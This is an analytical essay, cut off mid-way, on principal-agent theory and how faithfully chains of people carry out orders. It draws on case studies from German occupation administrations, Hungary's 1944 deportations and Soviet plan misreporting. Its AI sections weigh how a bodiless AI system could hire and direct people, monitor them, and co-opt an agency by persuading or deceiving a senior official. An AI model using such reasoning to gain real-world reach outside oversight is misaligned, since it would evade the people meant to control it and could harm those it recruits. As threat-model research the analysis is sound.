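# Acting through human intermediaries and what it means for AI directing organizations

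## Principals, agents and the losses between them

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting other people to carry out one's aims when they have aims of their own and know things that one does not. Economists and political scientists have studied it mostly in companies and governments, where owners act through managers and ministers act through officials. A principal is the person, organization or, lately, AI system that sets the aim. An agent is a person who acts for a principal. Many AI systems can now write to people, pay them and organize their work. These systems have no bodies, so what they could get done in the physical world depends on the people they can reach.

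Suppose an AI system has to get a rack of computers installed in a rented room in a distant city. It can only send messages and make payments. It hires a contractor by email, and the contractor finds a driver and an electrician and instructs them by phone. The AI system is the principal and the three people are its agents. The contractor is also an intermediary, an agent who relays orders to others, and the people the order passes through form a chain. The system is monitoring when it asks for photographs or tests whether the computers respond over the network. The electrician has discretion, the practical freedom to decide where to run the cable and what to do about a damp wall. A driver who doesn't know that software placed the order, or what the computers are for, is an unwitting agent. If he finds out and tells a reporter, the chain has leaked.

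Some writers on AI risk believe an AI without a body could recruit all the people it needed to act for it this way. Whether it could depends a good deal on how faithfully chains of people carry out orders.

### Why agents depart from orders

The electrician earns a flat fee, so he gains by finishing early whether or not the wiring is sound. He also knows the state of the wall, which the principal does not. No instruction written in advance will cover what to do if the landlord turns up halfway through and asks what is going on. Different interests, private information and incomplete rules are the standard explanations of why agents stray from what their principals want. Principals respond with monitoring and what economists call bonding, such as a deposit that the agent forfeits if the job goes wrong. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarizes the theory, these measures reduce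 the loss without eliminating it.

The sociologist Max Weber described the kind of organization in which the loss ought to be smallest. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call his account, published posthumously in 1921/22, an ideal type, meaning a deliberately pure model. The officials in Weber's chapter "Bureaucracy" have fixed duties, obey the office above them, work from written files, and earn a salary and a career in return. Each is a small cog in a mechanism that only those at the top can start or stop. Because officials are loyal to the office rather than to the person who holds it, Weber concluded that the apparatus will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying enemy needs to replace only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned, the ministers he had made wholly dependent on him went on running their offices undismayed.

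An organization like that would suit a principal whom nobody has met. But Weber also thought that the master of a bureaucracy is a dilettante among experts, and that officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge secret. Their training makes them useful, but it also lets them hide things from him. An AI system that hires strangers one at a time has no such bureaucracy. It would have to take one over or work for someone who already had one.

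Obedience looks much less mechanical at the lower levels of an organization. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with the public and decide who gets what. Adding rules did not give managers more control over them. Welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones, and police officers could not make an arrest for every offence they saw, so they chose when to make one. Much of the work also called for judgement about a particular child or quarrel, which nobody could write down beforehand. Workers also wanted to get through the caseload safely and in their own way, while their managers wanted results.

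Lipsky's best example is Boston's housing authority. In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, it adopted a rule meant to stop staff from choosing who lived where. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, elderly poor whites. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files disappeared, and staff found only the ones they wanted to find. Project managers failed to report vacancies, or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst flats. The plan failed, and by Lipsky's account staff did not have to refuse any orders to defeat it.

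Some departures from the rules help the people whom the organization is supposed to serve. Veterans Administration hospitals, which treat former American soldiers, could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission, so doctors put people on the pre-admission list who were unlikely ever to be admitted. After the agency allowed outpatient care, one hospital's list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 people moved directly from it to the new programme. Excessive obedience, meanwhile, can do harm. Lipsky observed that police officers who dislike a captain can strictly enforce every parking regulation until the public is furious.

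The workers Lipsky described had resources that a driver on a one-day job lacks: civil service protection, unions, and managers who could not do the work without them. Lipsky also acknowledged that some jobs, such as traffic duty, leave little discretion. A distant principal's control therefore depends heavily on the kind of task. A driver told to move a box from one address to another has few choices to make, while someone sent to persuade a landlord must decide nearly everything about how to do it.

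In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates (1997) tested how far supervisors control public employees. They combined simulations with surveys, observational studies and administrative records of federal, state and local employees in the United States. How hard people worked depended on the kind of job they had been recruited to do and on their colleagues and clients, and had little to do with supervisors' power to coerce them. Brehm and Gates concluded that what supervisors could get from subordinates was limited mainly by the subordinates' own preferences, and that most subordinates preferred to do the job. Their later book, *Teaching, Tasks, and Trust*, gave middle managers a larger role, as people who teach and support front-line staff.

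The finding is about public servants, many of whom chose their work because they believed in it, so it may not apply to people hired for an afternoon. Still, it suggests that choosing the right people matters more than disciplining them. A principal that can write to ten thousand people and keep the forty who like the job has less need to force anyone to do it.

Close supervision can backfire. In *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups*, the economists Akerlof and Kranton drew on workers' stories and workplace ethnographies in which people who resent being watched slacken or sabotage the product. One steelworker put dents in the steel. In their model, a firm that monitors a worker learns more about what he does, but he comes to see himself as the firm's opponent, and it has to pay him more to do the work. An unmonitored worker is less hostile, but he and his workmates may settle on a norm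 that restricts output.

### Williamson's arithmetic of control loss

These problems can arise between one principal and one agent. Oliver Williamson, an economist interested in why firms do not grow without limit, worked out what happens when orders pass through many people. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (relevant pages reproduced in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*), started from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had each person retell a passage to the next. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Opinions were reversed, though the tellers believed they had left out only unessential matters. When people copied a drawing of an owl in the same way, it had become a recognizable cat after eighteen copies.

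Williamson defined control, written α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version α is the same at every link. An organization with n levels has n − 1 links between the top and the bottom, so

control kept = α^(n−1)

control loss = 1 − α^(n−1)

If each link keeps 90 percent of the intention, five links (six levels) keep 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. At 80 percent per link, they keep about 33 percent. The table also shows how many people are at the bottom level if everyone above them directs ten others.

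| Links | People at the bottom | Kept at 90% per link | Kept at 80% per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 64% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 33% |

The percentages per link are illustrations, not measurements. In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the economic theory, Mookherjee (2009) sets out the same model and points out that it doesn't explain where the loss comes from.

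A longer chain still gets more done in total. If each manager directs s people, the useful output of the whole organization is (αs)^(n−1), so with ten subordinates each and α at 0.9, another level multiplies output by nine. But it also multiplies the payroll by about ten, which eventually makes further growth unprofitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fully effective worker brings in three times his wage and that each level of managers earns one and a half times as much as the level below. The total wage bill per production worker is then about 1.18 times that worker's wage, however tall the hierarchy. Profit is highest with eight links at α = 0.9 but with only four at α = 0.8, so a modest change in how well each person follows orders greatly changes the most profitable size for the organization.

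The loss also matters more for some aims than for others. A principal who wants 100,000 leaflets delivered and gets 59,000 delivered has still covered a city. The loss is much more serious for a principal whose plan fails if any single step fails. For such plans, it may be better to read α as the chance that a link does its part correctly. With five links at 90 percent, the plan fails about two times in five.

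Williamson assumed that losses accumulate and that nothing repairs them. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring could correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. Their answer seems too quick, because an electrician who receives a nonsensical instruction can ring the person who wrote it. Bartlett's tellers also worked from memory, whereas an organization can send everyone the same written text, as Weber's officials did with their files. People can still misunderstand a written text, but it reaches them without being retold.

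### Watching without warning

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) made a different objection, arguing that the limit on firm size depends on whether workers know when someone is watching them. In their model, each worker chooses what share of the week to work. A supervisor checks each worker with some probability and docks the pay of anyone who has been idle, while unchecked workers receive full pay. If workers cannot tell when a check will come, one supervisor can keep several of them working. The supervisors work too, because someone above them checks them just as unpredictably. The owner can repeat this arrangement level after level without any decline in effort, so the height of the hierarchy does not limit the size of the firm.

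Warning the workers changes the result, because they then work only while the supervisor is watching. Getting half a week's work from each of ten people would take five weeks of watching every week. Hiring more supervisors does not help, because they too work only when watched. The owner must eventually do all the watching, and has only one week to give.

Economists disagree about how well the argument holds up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss it in a footnote, citing a 1981 paper by Antonio Camacho and William White as a mathematical refutation. Mookherjee's fuller treatment finds that it survives several more realistic variations, including some in which nobody can directly observe how hard the supervisors work. But the two models concern different losses, since Calvo and Wellisz wrote about effort and Williamson wrote about information. A surprise inspection may make the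 electrician work harder, but it won't fix an order that lost its meaning before it reached him.

Calvo and Wellisz also assumed that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in 1986. In his model the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide evidence that the job was easy, and the two share what the owner overpays. The owner's best defence is to reward the supervisor for producing such evidence and to weaken the worker's bonuses, which leaves less to share. The rewards cost money, and weaker bonuses reduce the worker's effort. The AI system in the example runs the same risk if it sees the electrician's work only in photographs that the contractor took.

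Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn themselves took the argument in the opposite direction, by letting control change over time. They modelled one superior and one perfectly honest, obedient subordinate. The superior has to ask the subordinate for the information she needs to give good orders. A little noise enters every message, so she knows slightly less than she thinks, asks slightly worse questions and gets less useful answers, on which she bases her next orders. In ten simulated runs of a hundred decisions each, control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight, and in the other two when the runs were extended. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable.

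That is a large claim to rest on this model. When the authors let the quality of answers fall in proportion to the quality of questions, control varied but did not collapse. It collapsed after they raised one term to the power of 1.2, which made answers deteriorate faster than questions. They cite Bartlett and other psychologists for this choice, but no measurement. They also state that the model proves nothing. Still, it offers a plausible account of how a principal can lose touch without any disloyalty, and the account applies fairly well to a principal that learns about the world only by asking.

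### When the AI system gives the orders

Most writing that connects agency theory with AI treats the AI system as the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) treats the discretion of AI agents, meaning software that acts by itself, as a problem for users who give them vague instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews how research on delegation has spread to AI systems that decide on people's behalf. Participants in the debate about what agency theory implies for AI risk also mostly treat AI as the agent, and ask how much it could keep for itself at the expense of the humans it serves. Economic models help them little, because economists have rarely modelled a principal less capable than its agent. Models of a capable firm dealing with error-prone individuals are easier to find, so in that one respect the existing theory fits an AI principal better than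 an AI agent.

There is less research on AI delegating to humans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that an AI agent can buy physical presence, or access that depends on a person's identity, and so get around the technical limits of its own software. In *Task delegation from AI to humans*, Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and conducted interviews on this kind of delegation. They found sources of tension specific to it and called for mechanisms beyond the classical remedies of agency theory. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment with 196 participants, who performed better and were more satisfied when an AI model delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. This is some evidence that people do not object to assignments just because they come from a machine,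 but it is little guide to how they would respond to assignments that were dangerous or wrong.

The biggest change may be a shorter chain of command. Human principals need layers of managers because their attention is limited. Under the Revelation Principle, a theorem Mookherjee describes, a principal who hears from and instructs everyone does at least as well as any hierarchy, provided that communication and information processing use no resources, agents do not collude, and the principal can commit to a contract. No real principal meets those conditions, but an AI system that runs in thousands of copies is less limited by attention than a human director. It could in principle direct 100,000 people over a single link, where a human with ten subordinates at each level needs five. If each link preserves 90 percent of control, total control would rise from 59 percent to 90 percent.

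Williamson would have doubted that α stayed at 90 percent. In an extended version of his model, it falls as the number of subordinates rises, because the superior has less time for each. The decline might be slower for an AI principal, because copies of a program don't have to share one working day. But copies cost money to run, and how well they manage people is an empirical question. A flat organization also lacks the foreman who knows the site and quietly corrects a bad order. Secrecy depends more on how many people know than on how many links the chain has.

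A principal can monitor agents by watching what they do or by measuring what they produce, and large organizations tend to rely on measurement. An AI system has little choice but to do the same, since it sees only what passes through a phone, a camera or an account. It can tell whether computers in a rented room have come online, but probably not whether an electrician bribed the landlord. It can randomly check digital work with almost no effort, but to check a building site it needs another person there, who is one more agent with his own interests.

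An AI system has a weaker hold over the people it directs than an employer does. The economist Herbert Simon defined authority as a worker's willingness to let the boss choose what he does, within an "area of acceptance". The officials Max Weber described had a wide area of acceptance because their salary, pension and rank depended on following orders. A stranger hired for a one-off payment has a narrower one, and an odd request may fall outside it. Most agency models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. An AI system cannot sue in its own name, so both it and the worker depend on whatever company or platform stands between them. Very often that company is the real principal, and the AI system supervises workers on its behalf, as a foreman would.

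How much this matters is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from principals as different as occupying armies and a program that runs a shop. We can compare the cases by asking four questions. How much of what the principal set out to do did it achieve through other people? What did the agents know about who was giving the orders and why? If they complied, did they do so for pay, from habit or fear, because they agreed with the aim, or because the task looked harmless? And how did the chain fail, whether through open refusal, quiet evasion as in Boston, distortion on the way up or down, or because somebody talked?

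## German rule through local administrations in occupied Europe

Between 1940 and 1945 Germany controlled much of western and northern Europe with few of its own officials. It had neither the people nor the money to run these countries directly, according to *General Introduction Part II*, a comparison by the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI). It relied instead on supervisory administrations, in which German officials gave instructions to the existing ministries, town halls and police forces. In Poland, by contrast, the occupiers pushed the local authorities aside and ruled by terror.

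The western system is close to a test of Weber's claim that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who takes control at the top. The occupiers used local administrations to find and deport Jews, among other things. Courts and historians have since examined the files, so we know a good deal about which officials complied, stalled or refused.

### How few Germans it took

Werner Best, a lawyer who had helped build up the Gestapo, headed the administrative section of the military government in Paris. In a 1941 comparison of German administrations in six occupied territories, he argued for supervising native officials rather than replacing them. Staff counts help explain the appeal. According to Canisa's *The Exception*, Germany at first sent only 89 officials to Denmark, a country of 3.8 million people, but 22,000 to France. The civilian administration in the Netherlands employed 1,596 officials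 in 1941. With populations of about 40 million in France and 9 million in the Netherlands, there was one German official for roughly every 43,000 Danes, 5,600 Dutch people or 1,800 French. These ratios are not Best's, and the French count may include kinds of staff that the others leave out, but Denmark plainly needed far fewer Germans than the other two.

Because the supervisors were so few, they depended on the people they supervised. The Dutch sociologist Cornelis Lammers described occupation administrations as intermediary organizations, which control others for a higher authority but get most of their information from the bodies beneath them. If they press too hard, those bodies send files late and stop passing on information. Their superiors also judge them by how quiet their territory is. Lammers therefore expected such supervisors to start pleading on behalf of the people they were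 supposed to control, and their superiors to tolerate some disobedience because punishing it would cause more trouble.

### Four countries

About three quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died during the German occupation. When the Dutch cabinet fled to London in May 1940, it told the secretaries-general, the permanent heads of the ministries, to stay and work with the Germans. They also had their own reasons to do so, since the economy now depended on Germany and Dutch Nazis might have taken their posts if they left. That autumn the Germans told public servants to declare on a form whether they had Jewish ancestry. Nearly all filled it in, and the Germans used the answers to dismiss Jewish employees.

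Jacobus Lentz, who ran the Dutch inspectorate of population registers, did more than anyone had demanded. Before the invasion, the government rejected his design for a compulsory identity card. He then offered it to the Germans, who found it harder to forge than their own. From 1941 Dutch adults had to carry the card, and the cards of Jews were marked with a large J. Municipal clerks registered the Jews in their towns that year, and Lentz's office kept the central index. Historians generally describe him as an official devoted to his registers rather than a Nazi.

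Hanns Rauter, the SS and police chief in the occupied Netherlands, took his orders from Himmler, and even the country's German governor had to ask him before using the police. By 1942 Rauter had reorganized the Dutch force so that it answered to him. In March he told Karel Frederiks, secretary-general of the interior, that the Jews were no longer the concern of the Dutch civil service. Frederiks protested in private but stayed in his post. In September regular Dutch policemen went from house to house during the evening curfew, arresting Jews. Within weeks they had become reluctant, and the Germans gave the work to special units of Dutch Nazis. According to NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023), the historian Gert Jan van Setten concluded that civil servants had cooperated closely with the occupier, and he found that a "staggering" number of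 the occupier's administrative measures were still in force after the war.

About 40 percent of Belgium's 66,000 Jews died. The Belgian secretaries-general at first objected that their constitution and the Hague Convention forbade discrimination by race or religion, but they too gave way under pressure. The mayors of greater Brussels refused when the Germans asked them to hand out yellow stars in June 1942. Jules Coelst, the acting mayor of Brussels, wrote on their behalf that they would not take part in a measure that attacked the dignity of any human being. The Germans had to distribute the stars another way. But the same town halls had already compiled registers of Jews in 1940, which were more useful to the Germans than handing out the stars would have been.

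Antwerp's city government did distribute the stars, and its police helped with the arrests that August. Belgian regular police took a direct part in deporting about 4,300 people, most of them from Antwerp. The Germans deported about two thirds of the Jews in Antwerp and well under half of those in Brussels. The two cities had the same occupier and the same national laws, which makes the comparison useful, but Antwerp also had a stronger antisemitic movement and a more zealous branch of the German security police.

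France had about 320,000 Jews, and a quarter of them died. Its government had moved to Vichy, in the unoccupied south, under Marshal Pétain, and passed its own antisemitic laws from October 1940. In July 1942 Karl Oberg, the SS chief in Paris, offered the French police more autonomy if they would help with deportations. Pétain, his minister Pierre Laval and the police chief René Bousquet agreed, on condition that the police arrested only foreign and stateless Jews. Oberg had about 7,400 German policemen, while Bousquet had about 100,000 French ones. Two weeks later the Paris police arrested nearly 13,000 people, including children with French citizenship, using lists that French officials had drawn up.

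After protests by church leaders and pressure from the United States, Laval refused in early September to continue the arrests. Eichmann's office had thirty trains ready for October and could not use any of them. Himmler backed the police chiefs in Paris, who cared more about keeping French factories working and getting French help against the resistance than about filling the trains. In August 1943 Pétain refused to strip Jewish immigrants of their French citizenship, and another set of deportation plans collapsed.

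Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts and police, and dealt with Germany through diplomats. The Danish government treated the position of the country's Jews as an internal matter that Germany had promised to leave alone, and German officials in Copenhagen largely accepted this. One of their reports, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Report on the Situation of Danish Jewry and Public Opinion*, advised that German interests did not require measures against the Jews for the time being. Its writer was nevertheless already preparing for a "total arrangement" later.

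The arrangement broke down in August 1943, when the Danish government resigned rather than accept new German demands after strikes and sabotage. Best, by then the German plenipotentiary in Copenhagen, proposed deporting Denmark's Jews on 8 September, and Hitler approved the plan nine days later. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Best then had second thoughts about the political consequences and told Georg Duckwitz, an attaché, what was coming. Duckwitz and other German officials warned Danes, who alerted the Jewish community. The leak came from the principal's own staff, and Best may have wanted it. When German police went from door to door on the night of 1 October, they found fewer than 300 people. Danes took most of the others by boat to neutral Sweden. The historian Therkel Stræde estimates that 98 percent of Denmark's some 8,000 Jews survived.

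### Why the death rates differed

Local policemen are a seemingly obvious explanation that the figures do not support very well. The table below uses the numbers in the EHRI comparison and rough wartime populations.

| | France | Belgium | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Jews who died | 25% | about 40% | 75% |
| German policemen | 7,400 | 1,800 | 4,700 |
| Inhabitants per German policeman | 5,400 | 4,600 | 1,900 |
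| Share of all Jews seized by regular local police | 15% | 7% | 19% |
| Share seized in other ways | 10% | 31% | 58% |

The French figure for local police includes people who died in camps under French administration. The French and Dutch figures for local police are about equal as shares of the Jewish population. The countries differ far more in the last row, which covers arrests by German forces and by local Nazis under their command, along with people who obeyed a written summons. The countries rank in the same order by density of German police as in the last row, though three countries are too few to establish a rule. Griffioen and Zeller attribute about a third of the difference between the Belgian and Dutch death rates to the Dutch police, because arrests by regular local officers account for 12 of the 35 percentage points. The arithmetic is sound, but it explains the difference only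 if nobody else would have caught the people whom the Dutch police arrested.

Helen Fein's *Accounting for Genocide* (1979) was the first large statistical comparison of national death rates. She attributed most of the variation to how tightly the SS controlled a country and how successful antisemitic movements had been there before the war. Her emphasis on the SS fits the Netherlands, where Rauter had a free hand, but her emphasis on prewar antisemitism fits poorly because antisemitism was much weaker in Dutch politics than in French politics.

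Ethan Hollander's *Hegemony and the Holocaust* (2017) argues that senior officials who stayed in office and helped Germany could often trade loyal military and economic cooperation for an incomplete deportation of local Jews. Some had moral objections to deportation, while others resisted it because it was unpopular. The Dutch study *Collaboreren op niveau* compared occupation regimes by the level at which the two sides dealt with each other: the national government, the top civil servants, or local and regional officials. It concludes that, other things being equal, both occupier and occupied did better when they dealt with each other at a higher level. Denmark dealt with Germany through its national government, while the Dutch officials had no government above them with which to bargain.

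Vichy fits the argument less well. Its bargain protected French citizens for a time by giving up foreigners, and about 55,000 of the 80,000 who died in France were immigrants or refugees. Griffioen and Zeller estimate that the Germans could not have deported nearly so many from France on their own. A government with something to trade could slow deportations or speed them up, and Vichy did both within ten weeks. The Germans also left governments in place where they expected cooperation or had little at stake, so some of the apparent effect of collaboration may come from their reasons for allowing it.

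Several differences have little to do with administration. Sweden was a short boat trip from Copenhagen and willing to take everyone, and the Danes had to hide only 8,000 people for a few weeks. In Belgium more than 90 percent of the Jews were immigrants. Violent street round-ups in the summer of 1942 drove many who had escaped arrest underground, where Jewish communists and Zionists had built a joint network by September. Dutch Jews had lived as citizens for generations and tended to cling to legal postponements. The German police issued up to 46,000 temporary exemptions through the Amsterdam Jewish Council and then withdrew them in stages, arresting people who had stayed at their registered addresses. Forced labour drafts also gave Belgians and the French a reason to build hiding networks in late 1942, about eight months before the Dutch did.

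Local differences within one country are even harder to attribute to its national administration. In *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019), Robert Braun found that Jews in the Low Countries were more likely to be rescued near congregations that were a local religious minority, such as Catholics in a Protestant district. He suggests that these congregations felt more sympathy for another minority and were better at keeping secrets because they were close-knit.

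### Hungary in 1944

Hungary is the hardest case for the view that a government in office protects people. It was Germany's ally and had its own antisemitic laws, but its head of state, the regent Miklós Horthy, had resisted German pressure to deport its Jews. More than 700,000 were still alive there in early 1944. After German troops occupied the country on 19 March, Horthy stayed in office and appointed a government acceptable to Berlin.

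Adolf Eichmann, who organized deportations for the SS, arrived in Hungary with perhaps 150 to 200 people, including drivers and clerks, too few to search the villages of a whole country. Randolph Braham's *The Politics of Genocide*, the standard history, describes how Hungarian officials carried out the deportations for them. László Endre and László Baky, state secretaries in the Interior Ministry, issued the orders. Mayors and local officials supplied lists of Jewish residents. The gendarmerie, a rural police force of about 20,000 men, drove families out of their homes, held them in ghettos and brickyards, searched them for valuables and loaded them into goods wagons.

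Between 15 May and 9 July these men deported about 437,000 people on some 147 trains, nearly all to Auschwitz, where the SS killed most of them on arrival. The deportations averaged about 7,800 people a day, faster than in any other country, and came to more than 2,000 people for each member of Eichmann's unit.

By early July Horthy had several reasons to stop the deportations. The Pope, President Roosevelt and the King of Sweden had appealed to him, and a report by two men who had escaped from Auschwitz was circulating in Budapest and abroad. The Allies had landed in Normandy, and American aircraft bombed Budapest on 2 July. Horthy also suspected that the gendarmes Baky had brought into the capital were there to overthrow him, and troops loyal to him made them leave. Around 7 July he ordered an end to the deportations. Trains from the outskirts of Budapest ran for another day or two, and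 then the gendarmes stopped filling them. About 200,000 Jews remained in the city.

Eichmann tried to continue the deportations without Horthy. On 14 July his men sent off a train from the camp at Kistarcsa, but the Jewish Council alerted Horthy, who had it turned back. Five days later Eichmann kept the council's leaders in his office all day so that they could not raise the alarm, and deported about 1,200 people. He needed this trick to send one train without the gendarmes, who had been filling two or three a day.

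Horthy's order held for three months. In October he announced an armistice with the Soviet Union, and the Germans forced him out and gave power to the Arrow Cross, a Hungarian fascist party. Its men murdered thousands of Jews in Budapest, and the new regime sent tens of thousands on foot towards Austria. Hungary supports part of Hollander's argument, because a government with some independence had kept most of its Jews alive until 1944. But it also shows a limit of the argument, because the same state apparatus made the deportations faster than the SS could have managed anywhere by itself.

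### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500, had an explicit choice. Many were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg with little military experience. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered them outside the Polish town of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, by several accounts, he told them to select the Jewish men who were fit for work and shoot the remaining Jews, including women and children. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

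In July 1942, the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101 offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, Poland, and about a dozen accepted. The battalion shot at least 1,500 people before nightfall. After the killing began, more men asked their sergeants for other duties, lingered in the houses they were searching, or slipped away among the trucks. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs the day from interrogations that West German prosecutors carried out in the 1960s. It estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of it, and at least 80 percent kept shooting.

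Very little happened to the men who refused. When a captain began to berate the first man to step forward, Trapp protected the man. Comrades called those who refused weaklings. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann said he would not shoot defenceless women and children. He escorted the selected workers instead, and later obtained a transfer back to Hamburg. Browning also observed that in decades of trials, defence lawyers had never documented a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

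Refusal became rarer after Józefów because the policemen's work changed. At the next massacre, auxiliaries recruited largely from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting. In many later operations, the policemen cleared ghettos and loaded Jews onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, where others killed them out of the policemen's sight. By the end of 1943, the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting some 45,000.

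Daniel Goldhagen read the same interrogations and came to a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men killed because they shared a specifically German belief that Jews had to be eliminated. He pointed to the men's gratuitous cruelty, to the photographs they took and passed around, and to the fact that nearly everyone who had permission to refuse stayed. He set aside most of what the men later said about their reluctance because they were talking to prosecutors and had reason to lie.

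Browning gave more weight to conformity, deference to authority, career concerns and the brutalizing effect of the killing itself than to antisemitism, though he did not deny that antisemitism mattered. Men who stepped out left an ugly task to their comrades, and many called themselves weak, which avoided accusing the others. He compared the men's behaviour with that of the subjects in Milgram's obedience experiments, while noting the differences. He pointed out, against Goldhagen, that the non-German auxiliaries and Romanian troops killed just as readily. Goldhagen's rule for discarding testimony was also likely to leave him with the evidence that suited his argument.

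Most historians have found Browning's mixed explanation more convincing, and the comparison with other nationalities seems to weaken any explanation that applies only to Germans. Historians cannot tell from the testimony how much each man believed. The dispute matters a great deal for a distant principal because, if Goldhagen was right, it must find people who already share its hatred. On Browning's account, it can use almost anyone in the unit, as long as each man finds refusing more awkward than going along.

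### What kept the offices working

Few of the people involved faced what Trapp's men faced. A clerk in a Dutch town hall copied names on to cards, and a railwayman drew up a timetable. Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) describes how the German railways billed the police for deportees at third-class fares, with half price for children under ten and a discount for large groups. It also recounts how another 20,000 Jews and 5,000 Gypsies were sent to the overcrowded ghetto at Łódź despite objections that there would be seven people to a room, that the newcomers would disrupt production in the factories, and that flies from the latrine ditches would trouble the German quarter.

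How much these people knew depended on their place in the chain. Dutch officials and policemen knew that they were working for the Germans, so they were not unwitting agents in the strict sense. They knew less about where the deportees were going. The Germans spoke of "work in the East" and presented the transit camp at Vught as a labour camp. People who suspected worse could tell themselves that they were only drawing up a list or escorting people to a station.

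Most of the orders also looked lawful. The Dutch cabinet had told its secretaries-general to stay in their posts, the French police were carrying out a decision of their own government, and the Hungarian gendarmes acted under a regent who had not resigned. An AI system trying to use an existing agency would similarly need its orders to reach the staff from the person who normally signed them. It might manage this by persuading or deceiving one senior official, which would be far easier than recruiting thousands of strangers. However, every bargain described here was made with a German army in the country, and an AI system would not have an army there.

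Compliance usually helped an official's career, sometimes even after the war. Maurice Papon was secretary-general of the Gironde prefecture, around Bordeaux, and later became prefect of police in Paris and a government minister. It was 1998 before a court convicted him of assisting in the deportation of Jews. Hollander, who interviewed him in 2004, puts the number deported at about 1,500 in *The Banality of Judgment*. Frederiks and others could also argue that a worse man would take their post if they left it. They were often right, so the argument was very hard to answer and could justify almost any order.

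Some officials did not wait for orders. Ian Kershaw took the phrase "working towards the Führer" from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, who said everyone had a duty to act as Hitler would wish without waiting for instructions. Kershaw used the phrase to explain how policies became steadily more radical under Hitler, who disliked paperwork and rarely gave detailed orders. Subordinates competed for his favour by guessing what he wanted and going further. Williamson's calculation does not account for this, because it treats every link as losing part of the intention and never adding to it.

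This kind of initiative saves a principal a great deal of supervision, but it works only if everybody knows the aims and people believe in the rewards. It also creates rivalry. *Wie die Made im Speck?*, a Danish study of the occupation in the port of Esbjerg, describes a German chain of command in Denmark so unclear that each authority seemed to set its own rules for dealing with the Danes. The air force and navy obstructed the diplomats who were trying to keep the country calm.

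Refusal had the most effect when it came from someone whom a whole office obeyed. The dozen men who stepped out at Józefów avoided killing, but their battalion finished the massacre the same day. Thousands of policemen had filled the deportation trains out of habitual obedience, and the same habit led them to stop when Laval and Horthy refused. Many would have continued without orders to stop.

Rank alone did not give an official leverage, though, if the Germans could do without his office. Rauter went around Frederiks, whose police he already controlled. In Denmark, Best demanded in May 1944 that the police guard 57 businesses against resistance sabotage. The Danes refused, and in September the Germans arrested some 2,000 policemen and deported them to concentration camps. The Germans then had to police Denmark themselves, with the help of a small corps of Danish collaborators.

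## False reporting and secrecy in the Soviet command economy

Soviet leaders set production targets for tens of thousands of factories and farms, and they learned the results mainly from managers whose pay depended on those results. This made compliance harder to check than it was for German occupiers, who could usually tell from how full a train was whether local officials had obeyed a deportation order. Few Soviet managers openly refused a target, but many falsely reported meeting one.

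### Targets down, reports up

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set national priorities, and planners turned these into output quotas for each ministry and region. Ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among their enterprises. A factory director's quota was set in rubles at fixed prices, and a collective farm chairman's was set in tons. These plans had the force of law. Managers reported their output as a percentage of the plan, and officials at each level added up the reports from below and sent the total to the level above.

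A director who fell one percentage point short of his monthly quota lost a bonus that was usually worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary. His deputies lost money too, and repeated failure could damage his career. Much of this was outside his control, since supplies came late and a ministry could suddenly raise the quota. Sensible directors therefore kept spare machines, materials and even workers. They had to hide these reserves, because planners who found them would order the factory to use them.

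A good year brought its own penalty. Planners based the next target partly on the last result, so a manager who showed what his factory could do had to do it again the following year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman analysed it mathematically in 1980. In a simple version, a manager earns a bonus b for every unit above his target, and planners raise the next year's target by a fraction λ of the excess. One extra unit this year then raises his target by λ next year, by λ(1 − λ) the year after, and so on. If he discounts future income at a yearly rate r, the extra unit is worth

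b × r / (r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10 percent and λ at one half, he keeps only a sixth of the bonus he appears to earn, and he keeps none of it if he cares about future years as much as this one.

### Harrison's fraud files

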